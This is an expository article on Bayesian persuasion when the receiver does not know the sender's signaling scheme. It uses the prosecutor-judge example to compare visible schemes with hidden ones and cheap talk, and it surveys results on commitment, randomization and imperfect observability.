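# Bayesian Persuasion When the Receiver Does Not Know the Signaling Scheme

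## What the standard model assumes the receiver knows

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how a sender can influence a receiver's decision by choosing what information she will get. Schools do this when they decide how finely to grade, drug companies when they design a trial, and prosecutors when they choose which forensic tests to order. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model the form that economists now treat as standard. In it, the receiver correctly applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The sender can still gain even though she knows he has an interest in her decision and discounts the information accordingly.

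The sender gains only because the receiver knows the rule that produced the information, including its exact probabilities. Most presentations of the model state this condition in a single line.

### The model

The sender controls the information; the receiver sees it and then acts. Both care about some fact, the state of the world, which neither knows at the outset, and both start from the same prior, a probability for each possible state. The sender chooses a signaling scheme: a rule giving, for each state, the probabilities with which each signal is sent. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call the rule itself a "signal" and the message a "signal realization", which trips up many first-time readers.) In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of moves:

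1. The sender chooses a scheme π.
2. The receiver observes which scheme he chose.
3. Nature draws the state ω from the prior μ₀.
4. Nature draws a signal s, using the probabilities that π assigns to ω.
5. The receiver sees s.
6. The receiver acts.

Between the last two steps the receiver works out her posterior, the belief she holds after seeing the signal:

μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′), with the sum running over all states ω′.

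She then takes whichever action has the highest expected payoff under that belief. Kamenica calls her behavior "mechanical", and it is, provided she has the inputs. The formula requires the probability that each state would produce the signal she saw, including the states that did not occur. She gets those probabilities from step 2, not from the signal itself.

Some accounts do not include a separate step in which the receiver observes the signaling scheme. In the timeline in *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), a survey of the wider field, the designer "picks and commits to" a rule, the state occurs, messages go out and the players act. The players still know the rule, because Bergemann and Morris treat that knowledge as part of commitment.

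### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model with a courtroom example. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor and judge agree that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision (convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent) and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her posterior for guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Economists call such a sender's motives transparent because his payoff depends on the receiver's action and not on the state. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses to call, which tests to run and what to ask the experts), and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

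If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, and she acquits. If he orders an investigation that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts all the guilty and none of the innocent, so the probability of conviction is 0.3.

An investigation with two outcomes does better. It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. Out of a hundred defendants, thirty are guilty and seventy are innocent, so it returns "guilty" for all thirty guilty defendants and for thirty of the innocent ones. When the judge sees "guilty", her posterior that the defendant is guilty is therefore exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She acquits the other forty, certain that they are innocent. The probability of conviction is 0.6, even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent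 and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

The judge gains nothing from the signal. Under the prosecutor's best scheme, she decides correctly for 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants out of 100, the same 70 percent she would get right by acquitting everyone without evidence.

To see what the prosecutor is trading, let x be the share of innocent defendants who get the signal "guilty", and keep the guilty all labelled correctly. The signal then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7x, and the judge's posterior after seeing it is

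q = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

Rearranged, the probability of the signal is 0.3/q. As long as q is at least 0.5, this is also the probability of conviction.

| Posterior q after "guilty" | Share x of the innocent labelled "guilty" | Probability of conviction, 0.3/q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3/7 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 2/7 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1/7 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

Making the signal more credible reduces convictions, so the prosecutor wants the least credible signal that still persuades the judge to convict. That signal brings her belief in guilt exactly to her threshold of 0.5. Below 0.5 the formula no longer gives the probability of conviction, because she acquits everyone.

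No other scheme, even one that uses more signals or lets some guilty defendants off, can make the judge convict with probability above 0.6. Under any scheme, the judge's posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior, a condition Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here her posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the judge convicts with probability p, and convicts only at posteriors of 0.5 or more, those convictions contribute at least 0.5p to the average. Since the average is 0.3, p cannot exceed 0.6.

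Bayes plausibility is also the only constraint, since every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior has a scheme that produces it. In that scheme, the probability of a signal in a given state is the posterior for that state times the overall probability of the signal, divided by the prior for the state. For "guilty" in the innocent state this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7 as before. The sender can therefore choose directly among distributions of posteriors instead of among schemes.

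The prosecutor's payoff, graphed against the judge's posterior, is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 onward. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the posterior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. A scheme that splits the judge's belief between two posteriors earns the prosecutor the height, at the prior, of the line joining the corresponding two points on the payoff graph. The envelope gives the greatest height such a line can reach. At the prior of 0.3 it is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the persuasion value, written U*, the sender's highest expected payoff when the scheme is binding and known. If the envelope and the payoff are equal at the prior, the sender has nothing to gain, so a prosecutor facing a judge who already leans to conviction should keep quiet. The technique predates the model. Kamenica traces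 it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who in the 1960s worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on whether American negotiating behavior might give away facts about the American arsenal.

### The judge on the fence

At a posterior of exactly 0.5, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict on "guilty", the prosecutor could label a few more innocent defendants "guilty" and she would still convict. He therefore does this until she is indifferent, and in the model she then convicts.

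In this example, the prosecutor's 0.6 does not depend on assuming that the judge breaks ties in his favor, as *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows by a general argument. If she acquits whenever she is indifferent, he can aim for a posterior of 0.501 and win a conviction with probability 0.3/0.501, or about 0.599. By aiming closer to 0.5, he can get as close to 0.6 as he likes. In equilibrium the judge has to convict when indifferent, because otherwise the prosecutor would have no best scheme, just as a player offered nothing in a take-it-or-leave-it bargain has to accept. For finite models, the paper's condition is that every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal one at some other belief, which holds for both acquittal and conviction.

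The sender cannot always avoid relying on the receiver to break ties in his favor. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a judge regards life imprisonment and death as equally just, while the prosecutor's payoff is 1 for life imprisonment, 0 for acquittal and −1 for death. No evidence can make the judge strictly prefer the life sentence. Their example uses a prior of 0.25. At a prior of 0.3, the scheme above gives the prosecutor an expected payoff of 0.6 if the judge chooses life imprisonment when she convicts and −0.6 if she chooses death, in which case he would do better to reveal nothing.

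The repair at 0.501 works because the judge observes the scheme. When the prosecutor lowers x, the probability that an innocent person is labeled "guilty", she sees the change and her posterior rises. Lipnowski and colleagues define the receiver's strategy as a function of both the signal and the scheme. If the judge cannot observe the scheme, the prosecutor cannot raise her confidence by changing it, and any error that puts her estimate of x slightly above 3/7 turns every conviction into an acquittal. Worst-case theory is an attempt to quantify this fragility.

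### Three assumptions under one name

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates what economists call the commitment assumption into three assumptions. Information gathering is public, so the receiver knows which scheme the sender has chosen; the sender discloses everything he learns; and he cannot forge or misreport a result. In the courtroom example, the judge knows which tests the prosecutor ordered and how often each one errs, she sees every result, and the laboratory reports are genuine.

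Kamenica and Gentzkow show that one of the three, the duty to disclose, is unnecessary if the other two hold. The equilibrium outcomes stay the same if the prosecutor sees the result in private and decides how much of it to pass on, as long as whatever he passes on is true. The judge knows that he ran the test, and a prosecutor with a "guilty" result would show it. So when he shows nothing, she concludes that the result was "innocent" and acquits, as she would have done on seeing it. But if she does not know whether he ran a test, or which one, she can no longer draw this inference, because silence might mean a bad result or no result at all. Arieli and Stewart study a sender who gathers information in private and hides whatever he chooses. Whether genuine evidence alone can restore his payoff is a separate question.

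Public knowledge of the scheme is also distinct from the sender's being bound by it, though "commitment" covers both. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, compare two models that separate them. In the model by Probine and colleagues, a fixed scheme generates every signal and the sender cannot depart from it, but the receiver does not initially know the scheme. In Min's model, the sender announces a scheme to the receiver. With some fixed probability that scheme generates the signal; otherwise the sender reports whatever suits him, and the receiver cannot tell which has happened.

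Suppose the prosecutor in the courtroom example writes a rulebook that his staff follow exactly, but the judge never reads it. Her response to each label cannot depend on the rules he chose, so he has no reason to stop at labelling 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty. He might as well label everyone guilty. A judge who thinks this through ignores the label and acquits, and the prosecutor's value falls from 0.6 to zero even though no one has broken a rule. Commitment keeps a sender to his scheme after he learns the state, but he has a reason to choose a moderate scheme only if the receiver can see the scheme he is committed to.

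### How its authors defend the assumption

Kamenica and Gentzkow grant that the assumption is strong and list settings where they think it holds anyway. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by withholding material evidence favorable to the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer unfavorable evidence. Other senders know everything but follow a fixed disclosure rule, such as a school with a coarse grading policy or an agency that scores hospitals. Organizations also commit themselves by contract or by reputation. Academic departments, for example, have set rules about what they will collect for a tenure review. Medical journals will consider a randomized trial only if its investigators registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and drug companies must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration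 ahead of time. The last examples are demonstrations in front of the customer, such as a public taste test or a trial version of a program.

These cases differ in which of the three parts they support. *Brady* secures disclosure, but the judge still doesn't learn how often the prosecutor's chosen tests point to innocent people, which is the number she needs. Registration comes much closer, since the design is on record before the data exist. The taste test gives the receiver everything, because she watches the experiment as well as the result. The grading case depends on employers knowing the school's policy. Kamenica says explicitly that the way the school assigns grades must be publicly known, whether or not the school already knows each student's ability. His police patrol example has the same structure. A driver speeds on a given mile unless the chance of meeting a patrol there, times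 the fine, exceeds the pleasure of speeding. When speeding is tempting enough, the police do best with patrols that are neither fully random nor fully predictable. Such patrols deter only drivers who know roughly which miles get patrols and how often.

The standard model makes two smaller assumptions that are easy to defend. It assumes the prosecutor can order an investigation that uncovers the whole truth, which holds if we define the state as whatever the best available investigation would reveal. It also assumes he stops investigating after a disappointing result, and in the example he never wants to continue. The judge already convicts after "guilty", and after "innocent" she is certain the defendant is innocent, so no further test can change her mind.

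Kamenica and Gentzkow's last defense does not depend on commitment being realistic. They show that even if the sender cannot commit, his gain under commitment is an upper bound on what he could get from any other form of communication between the same two rational parties. The prosecutor can therefore get at most 0.6. The proof is essentially the averaging argument above, so it requires the judge to have correct beliefs about the prosecutor's behavior. Bergemann and Morris similarly allow that commitment "may be problematic in many settings" but keep it as a benchmark. They add that much of their own work involves no actual designer. The analyst only imagines one to find the range of outcomes that different information could produce, so there is no commitment to enforce.

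Kamenica, who co-wrote the original article, had moved some way toward its critics ten years later. In *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, an editorial for a journal issue on persuasion, Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021) write that a commitment to randomized messages is "difficult to verify and enforce". An inspector may be unable to tell a truly random message from one that the sender picked from the permitted list. They add that a prosecutor may have only a handful of forensic tests to choose from and be unable to design a new one. Both points apply to the running example, because its best scheme requires a random error in exactly 3/7 of innocent cases and the judge in any one case sees a single word.

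### A complaint from political science

The model has spread well beyond economics and has drawn some criticism. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, compares it with four older explanations of why anyone listens to an interested party: some messages are easier to send for those with good news, the two sides share interests, the claims can be checked, or the speaker has a reputation to protect. He counts Google Scholar search results from 2012 to 2021 and finds that "Bayesian persuasion" rose from almost no results to nearly as many as "costly signaling". He also finds that the 2011 article overtook the classic papers on costly signaling and cheap talk (costless, unverifiable messages sent without commitment) in citations per year. He presents these counts as only suggestive, and they measure the model's popularity, not whether it is wrong.

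Little's challenge is that he cannot name a "clean and widely applicable insight" that the commitment models supply and the others do not. Game theorists already knew that senders do better if they can bind themselves, and the tension between sending good news often and having people believe it arises without commitment too. This challenge does not depend on commitment being unrealistic. Little does call full commitment a stretch for most conversation between individuals, and he doubts that politicians in a heated campaign can bind themselves not to exaggerate. But he also defends the assumption. A sender who might slip can offset the risk by promising to lie a little less, and a government that gives its newspapers standing guidance on how much criticism to print is choosing something like a scheme.

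The standard model also requires the prosecutor to know the judge's threshold for convicting, an assumption that gets less attention than it should. Commitment helps the prosecutor only because the judge's decision jumps at a threshold and the prosecutor knows where it is. If judges' thresholds were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, and he could not tell which judge he would face, the chance of conviction would equal the judge's posterior probability of guilt. Posteriors average to the prior of 0.3, so every scheme would give a 0.3 chance of conviction, and the prosecutor would gain nothing from the judge knowing the scheme perfectly.

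Several authors have shown that repeated dealings or verifiable claims can give a sender the same payoff as commitment. Little writes that these results may justify assuming commitment as a shortcut, but do not show that commitment is what persuades people in practice. His point applies to much of the theory since 2011.

### How knowledge of the scheme can fail

A receiver can fail to complete step 2 in several ways, which require different theories. For example, she may not see the scheme at all, as with the rulebook in the drawer, and have to infer what the sender would have chosen.

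The receiver may know only part of the signaling scheme. The judge might know that the prosecutor sent samples to a laboratory but not know the laboratory's error rate, or she might know the announced procedure but not whether he followed it this time. Min's model fits the second case. The announcement binds with probability ρ, which is the chance that the signal comes from the announced scheme.

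The receiver may also be wrong about the signaling scheme. Little cites evidence that heavy viewers of Fox News do not fully adjust for the channel's slant, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule to a mistaken scheme. The ceiling of 0.6 does not apply to such a receiver. A judge who believes that the prosecutor labels 3/7 of the innocent "guilty", when in fact he labels all of them "guilty", convicts every defendant.

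The receiver may also start without knowing the scheme and learn from experience. In the model of Probine and colleagues, as Zhang and Li describe it, she finds out the true state after each decision and uses the observed frequency of each state given each signal as her posterior. If the judge has seen ten past cases with the signal "guilty" under the prosecutor's best scheme, there is a more than one-in-three chance that fewer than five of those defendants were guilty, in which case she will acquit the next defendant with that signal.

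## Equilibrium theory: a binding scheme that the receiver cannot see

If the receiver cannot see the signaling scheme, a sender who must follow it faces the same equilibria as a sender engaged in cheap talk. For example, a prosecutor who follows a rulebook that the judge never reads does no better than one who tells her whatever he likes.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, split commitment into deciding on a scheme, announcing it truthfully and following it. Hiding the scheme removes only the announcement, but without it, deciding on a scheme and following it give the sender no benefit.

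### Why hiding the scheme undoes the commitment

Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, write each player's expected payoff as

U(π, r) = Σ μ₀(ω) π(s | ω) r(a | s) u(a, ω),

with the sum running over states, signals and actions. Here r(a | s) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after signal s, and u is the payoff of the player in question. They define a cheap-talk equilibrium as a pair (π, r) in which the sender cannot gain by changing π while r stays put, and the receiver cannot gain by changing r while π stays put. The hidden rulebook leads to the same pairs, for the following reasons.

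1. A receiver who sees the scheme can answer a new scheme with a new r. A receiver who does not see it can respond only to the signal, so the sender has to take r as fixed when he writes the rulebook.
2. With r fixed, the sender's payoff is a sum with one part for each state, and the part for state ω contains only the probabilities he chose for that state. He can therefore pick the best signals for a guilty defendant without a thought for what he wrote about innocent ones.
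3. A cheap-talk sender learns the state first and then looks for the best signal in that state, which is the same search. The sender with a rulebook has already written down whatever he would want to do on the day.
4. The receiver's problem does not change either. She sees a signal, works out what scheme the sender must be using, and applies Bayes' rule. In equilibrium she is right about the scheme.

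The commitment stops working at step 2. When the judge can see the scheme, each extra false "guilty" makes her trust the true ones less, so the prosecutor loses convictions. With r fixed, he can add false "guilty" signals without losing any.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual equilibrium concept for such games, also requires the receiver to respond sensibly to signals that the sender never uses. Kamenica and Lin note that this requirement does not change the possible outcomes in cheap talk, since the receiver can always treat an unused signal like one of the used ones.

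In section 1, the prosecutor whose rulebook the judge had not read labelled everyone "guilty", and the judge ignored the label. Having more signals to choose from doesn't help him. He uses only the signals that lead the judge to convict most often, so she convicts with the same probability after every signal he uses. If that probability were above zero, every posterior probability of guilt would be at least 0.5, but the posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3. The judge therefore acquits everyone, and the prosecutor's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0. She still decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, as she did when she could read the scheme, so the secrecy hurts only the prosecutor.

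The proof assumes that the prosecutor could have chosen any scheme. Suppose instead that he must send his samples to one of a few laboratories, each of which catches all the guilty but wrongly implicates some of the innocent, and that the judge knows the list but not his choice. She will assume he picked the laboratory that implicates the most innocent people. If that laboratory implicates 3/7 of the innocent, he still wins a conviction with probability 0.6, and if it implicates 2/7, with probability 0.5. But if the district also has a laboratory that implicates half of the innocent, a "guilty" result raises the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.46, so she never convicts. A short list of tests, which section 1 mentioned as a limit on what a prosecutor can design, can therefore help him when the judge can't see which test he ordered.

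### Not knowing the draw

The judge's ignorance of what "guilty" means in the case before her does not by itself explain the loss, because the prosecutor can lose nothing even when she is just as ignorant.

Suppose a court clerk tosses a coin to assign each case to one of two laboratories. Both return "guilty" for every guilty defendant. The strict laboratory never returns "guilty" for an innocent defendant, while the lax one does so for 6/7 of them. The judge knows all this but not which laboratory handled the case. Averaged over the two laboratories, an innocent defendant gets "guilty" with probability ½ × 0 + ½ × 6/7 = 3/7. The judge's posterior after "guilty" is exactly 0.5, she convicts, and the prosecutor's payoff is 0.6.

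The general rule is that if scheme k comes up with probability λₖ, whatever the state, then

P(s | ω) = Σ λₖ πₖ(s | ω),

with the sum running over the schemes. Bayes' rule needs only the left-hand side, so the receiver behaves as if she faced the average scheme.

In this example the prosecutor is better off because the judge can't see the coin. If she could, she would convict when the strict laboratory reports "guilty", which it does in 30 percent of its cases, and ignore the lax laboratory, whose "guilty" raises her belief that the defendant is guilty only to 1/3. The prosecutor would then win 15 percent of cases instead of 60.

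The independence matters because if the clerk sent the innocent to the lax laboratory and the guilty to the strict one, 6/7 of the innocent would get a "guilty" result, and the judge would acquit. The judge must also know the odds of the coin. The case of a receiver who has no idea of the odds belongs to worst-case theory.

When the prosecutor chooses the laboratory himself, out of the judge's sight, he always picks the lax one if "guilty" ever leads to a conviction, because it returns "guilty" in 90 percent of cases instead of 30. The judge knows this and acquits. She has no less information about the laboratory than she had with the coin, but the prosecutor can now switch laboratories without her noticing and has an incentive to do so.

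Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, finds the same temptation in a richer model, where the sender gathers information in secret and can misreport it only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, something must deter her from "undetectably worsening the meaning of the messages she sends". The receiver is as skeptical as possible about every claim and learns everything the sender found out. Making claims easier to verify helps the sender in much the same way as giving her more commitment power.

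### When a hidden scheme still persuades

The prosecutor loses their entire payoff, but other senders keep part of theirs. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows how much any sender keeps if they care only about the receiver's action.

Their opening example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker. One of two reforms is good, and she can pass either or keep the status quo. Call the reforms L and H and the status quo M. The think tank gets 1 if she passes L, 2 if she passes H and 0 if she does nothing, whichever reform is good. In the version here, her prior probability that H is the good one is 0.5. She prefers L when that probability is at most 0.2, H when it is at least 0.8, and M in between. (These are her preferences if M pays her 0, passing the good reform pays 1 and passing the bad one pays −4.)

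If the think tank says nothing, the receiver keeps the status quo and the think tank gets 0. Suppose it promises to reveal the truth, but she can't check whether it does. If she believed every recommendation, it would always recommend H, since H gives it a higher payoff. So truth-telling is not an equilibrium.

The think tank can remove its incentive to cheat by making the recommendation with the higher payoff less reliable. It recommends H whenever H is good and in a quarter of the cases where L is good, and otherwise recommends L. It therefore recommends H with probability 0.625. This recommendation raises the lawmaker's belief that H is good to exactly 0.8, where she is indifferent between H and M, and she passes H half of the time. Recommending H now yields 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as recommending L, so the think tank has no reason to cheat in either state and its overall payoff is 1.

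The best scheme is the same when the lawmaker can see it. The concave envelope at 0.5 lies on the line from posterior 0, where the payoff is 1, to posterior 0.8, where it is 2. Its value at 0.5 is therefore 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 2 = 1.625.

| What the lawmaker faces | Her response to "H" | Think tank's payoff | Lawmaker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | no signal; keeps M | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen scheme, best equilibrium | passes H half of the time | 1 | 0.375 |
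| Known scheme | always passes H | 1.625 | 0.375 |

The last two rows have the same information and the same payoff for the lawmaker, since she is indifferent when she sees "H". The difference comes from what she does when indifferent. If the scheme is hidden, she has to turn down half of the H recommendations, because otherwise the think tank would make too many of them. Her own payoffs give her no reason to split evenly, but the equilibrium requires it. The two sides must also settle on this equilibrium rather than the one where she ignores everything, which always exists in cheap talk. So 1 is the most that the think tank can get from a hidden scheme.

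The sender can't get more than 1 because all the signals in use must pay him the same amount, or he would drop the worse ones. A payoff above 1 would need every posterior to be at least 0.8, but posteriors must average to 0.5. Lipnowski and Ravid generalize this. If the worst signal in a scheme pays the sender at least what he would get from silence, then some cheap-talk equilibrium gives him that worst payoff. To build the equilibrium, he moves the posterior of each signal that pays more back toward the prior until the receiver is just willing to give him the lower payoff. He has no similar way to raise the payoff of the worst signal. The prosecutor has this problem because some signal must leave the judge's belief at 0.3 or below, and that signal earns him nothing.

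The same result can be shown on a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. If the receiver knows the scheme, the sender can join any two points on the graph, which gives the concave envelope. If the receiver cannot see the scheme, the sender can join only points of equal height. His best payoff is then given by the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never rises again once it has fallen. For the think tank, this curve is 1 below 0.8 and 2 from 0.8 on. The prosecutor's graph is 0 below the threshold and 1 from there on. Since it never falls, it is its own quasiconcave envelope, and the prosecutor's best payoff at 0.3 is 0.

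Lipnowski and Ravid also prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, then for nearly every prior, either the sender gets his best possible payoff from cheap talk or he would strictly gain from commitment. The think tank gets 2 without needing the lawmaker's trust if the lawmaker's prior is 0.8 or higher. At any lower prior above zero, a hidden scheme reduces its payoff.

A sender may lose little when the receiver cannot see the scheme. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a broker advises an investor and earns a fee on every unit she trades, whether she buys or sells. His best equilibrium is to tell her only whether her ideal holding is above or below the median. For example, if the ideal holding is uniform between 0 and 1, her current holding is 0.5 and the fee is 0.1, their formulas imply that the broker earns 0.015 with a hidden scheme and 0.016 with a visible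 one, under which he would tell her everything. He loses little because "buy" and "sell" are worth the same to him. A seller who wants a buyer to purchase any one of several products is in a similar position. Lipnowski and Ravid show that when the products look alike beforehand, this seller does best with cheap talk by naming the best product, and that commitment helps only if saying more about that product would raise sales.

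### When the payoff has no jump

Commitment is so valuable to the prosecutor because the judge switches suddenly at 0.5. Lipnowski (2020) showed that cheap talk gives the sender the full persuasion value when there are finitely many states and actions and the sender's payoff is a continuous function of the receiver's posterior. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) extends this result to a wide class of problems in which a principal sets the rules and an agent responds. The principal gains nothing from commitment if the agent has finitely many strategies and the principal's best payoff does not jump when the rules change slightly from the optimum.

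This rarely helps in practice, because with finitely many actions, continuity requires the sender to be indifferent between two actions at the belief where the receiver switches between them. Kamenica and Lin note that this holds only for a measure-zero set of preferences.

Putting the prosecutor in front of many different judges can smooth out the jump in the chance of conviction, but he can still do worse with a hidden scheme than with a visible one. Suppose the judges' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of conviction is then a continuous function of the posterior, staying at 0 up to 0.4 and rising to 1 at 0.6. The prosecutor wins half of all cases with a visible scheme that splits beliefs between 0 and 0.6, and none with a hidden one. Hancart's theorem does not apply, because a continuum of judges can respond in infinitely many ways. If the thresholds were instead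 spread from 0 to 1, as in section 1, even a visible scheme would gain him nothing.

### Commitment and randomization

The prosecutor's best scheme treats identical innocent defendants differently, and he needs the judge to see the scheme. Kamenica and Lin prove that these two facts are linked when there are finitely many states and actions. For all preferences except a set of measure zero, a sender strictly gains from commitment if and only if he strictly gains from randomizing, meaning that no scheme with one fixed signal per state does as well as his best one. Transparent motives fall in that exceptional set, but Kamenica and Lin show separately that the result holds for them too.

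If a sender's best visible scheme assigns one fixed signal to each state, he can generically hide it without loss. In the generic case, the receiver strictly prefers her action after each signal, so her responses would not change if he sent a different signal in some state with a small enough probability. If he preferred the action that follows that other signal, this change would make him better off, but his scheme was already the best. So he does not want to deviate in any state, and the scheme is already a cheap-talk equilibrium.

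Conversely, suppose a cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender the same payoff as commitment. Then the receiver does not mix between two actions. If she did, both players would have to be indifferent between those actions at the same belief, and generically the sender could gain by splitting that belief into two nearby ones. The sender almost never likes two actions equally in the same state, so all the signals he sends in a given state must lead to the same action, and he can replace them with a single signal.

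The think tank fits the pattern. Its best visible scheme recommends H in a random quarter of the L cases and gives it an expected payoff of 1.625, against 1.5 for always telling the truth, and commitment is worth 0.625 to it. The gains from randomization and commitment need not be similar in size. Kamenica and Lin construct cases where commitment is worth a great deal and randomization almost nothing, and cases where the reverse holds. Commitment can also be valuable when randomization is banned. A prosecutor who has to use one fixed signal per state would order the fully revealing investigation and win 30 percent of cases, as long as the judge knows he ordered it.

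Kamenica and Lin apply their theorem to school grades. Under discretionary grading, each employer sees one applicant's grade but not the scheme behind it. The school can instead publish a policy that restricts the scheme. The University of Chicago's business school, for example, caps the average grade in a course at B+, and its law school requires a set distribution of grades. The theorem implies that a school that gains from any such policy would ideally like to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are alike in everything that employers and the school care about. The school does not need to randomize, since it can base grades partly on something irrelevant, just as the prosecutor could sort innocent defendants by birthday.

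In the grading example, the scheme would become partly visible if a single employer saw every student's grade. She would then know the distribution of grades, which would give the school some commitment power even if it published nothing. Schools may also cap grades for other reasons, such as to stop professors from giving high marks to avoid complaints, so a cap alone does not prove that a school wants to grade unfairly.

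Kamenica and Lin measure how often a hidden scheme is as good as a visible one by the share of all possible preference profiles, with every payoff between 0 and 1, in which commitment has no value. With |A| actions, this share is at least 1/|A|^|A| for any prior that gives every state a positive probability, and it converges to that bound as the number of states grows. The bound is 1/4 for two actions, 1/27 for three and 1/256 for four.

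The number comes from a strategy in which the sender asks for his favorite action in each state. The receiver complies with a request for action a if, on average over the states where he wants a, she prefers it too. When preferences are arbitrary, she complies with each request with probability 1/|A|, and the strategy works only if she complies with all |A| of them. With many states, these are essentially the only cases where commitment does not help the sender, and he gets his ideal payoff in all of them. The receiver need not do well in these cases. For example, a prosecutor who faces a prior of 0.7 gets a conviction every time without giving the judge any information.

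The shares count every combination of payoffs equally, but real conflicts of interest do not arise that way. Prosecutors, sellers and lobbyists are senders because they want something regardless of the facts, so a quarter is probably too high for the two-action cases that people worry about. The equivalence with randomization is more useful, because finding the best visible scheme is a linear program, while even approximating the best cheap-talk payoff is computationally hard. An analyst can solve the linear program and check whether some optimal scheme uses one signal per state.

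### A scheme seen through slight noise

The receiver may also see the signaling scheme with occasional errors, a case between seeing it exactly and never seeing it. Game theorists studied this problem in the 1990s, with leaders and followers instead of senders and receivers.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who commits to a random strategy the follower can see does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. Computer scientists use this result to plan security patrols, reasoning that an attacker can watch the guards for weeks and learn their habits. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) notes that the simultaneous-move game is the more natural model if the attacker can't watch.

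Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower sees the leader's move with a slight error. He found that even a tiny error eliminates the advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a small game that shows how. The leader chooses S or C, and then the follower chooses S or C. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

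| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader's move. If she sees it, he plays S, she plays S, and he gets 4.80. If she can't see it, C is better for him whatever she does, so both play C and he gets 3.20. Now suppose she sees his move correctly 99 percent of the time. If she is sure that he plays S but sees C, she attributes it to the 1 percent error and still plays S. But if she plays S whatever she sees, he does better by playing C. However small the error, the only equilibrium without randomization is the one where both play C.

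Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random strategies. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 0.99. A follower who sees S plays S. A follower who sees C thinks it is equally likely to be a real C or an error, and plays S 49 percent of the time. The leader's payoff is about 4.78, approaching 4.80 as the error shrinks. They also propose a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which selects this mixed equilibrium.

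Later work reached conflicting conclusions. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in generic games with any number of players, at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation survives small observation errors. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, compared many processes by which players might learn or evolve their way to an equilibrium. Only one process always led to the leader's preferred outcome, and most typically ended with both players choosing C, even as the noise vanished. In Huck and Müller's laboratory experiment, however, most leaders chose S by the fifth round. With a 1 percent error, the number choosing S rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth, and with a 10 percent error it rose from 7 to 14. The sample is small, but the subjects did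 not converge on Bagwell's prediction.

*The Fragility of Commitment* replaces the error with a small cost of observing the leader's move. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the follower could not observe the move at all. Commitment becomes valuable again if the players are less than fully rational and make small mistakes.

No one seems to have published a persuasion version of Bagwell's game, in which the receiver would observe the chosen scheme with error. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* comes close, since its leader has private information, but it is not a persuasion model. In the models of partly binding schemes that Zhang and Li compare, the receiver instead doubts whether the announced scheme produced the signal.

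The prosecutor example here is therefore an illustration, not a known theorem. Suppose the prosecutor chooses between a moderate scheme, which labels 2/7 of the innocent "guilty", and one that labels everyone "guilty". The judge gets a report of which scheme he chose, and the report is wrong 1 percent of the time. If she is certain that he chose the moderate scheme, she dismisses any report to the contrary and convicts on "guilty", so he gains by switching to the other scheme. Without randomization, the only equilibrium is one where she always acquits, as in Bagwell's game.

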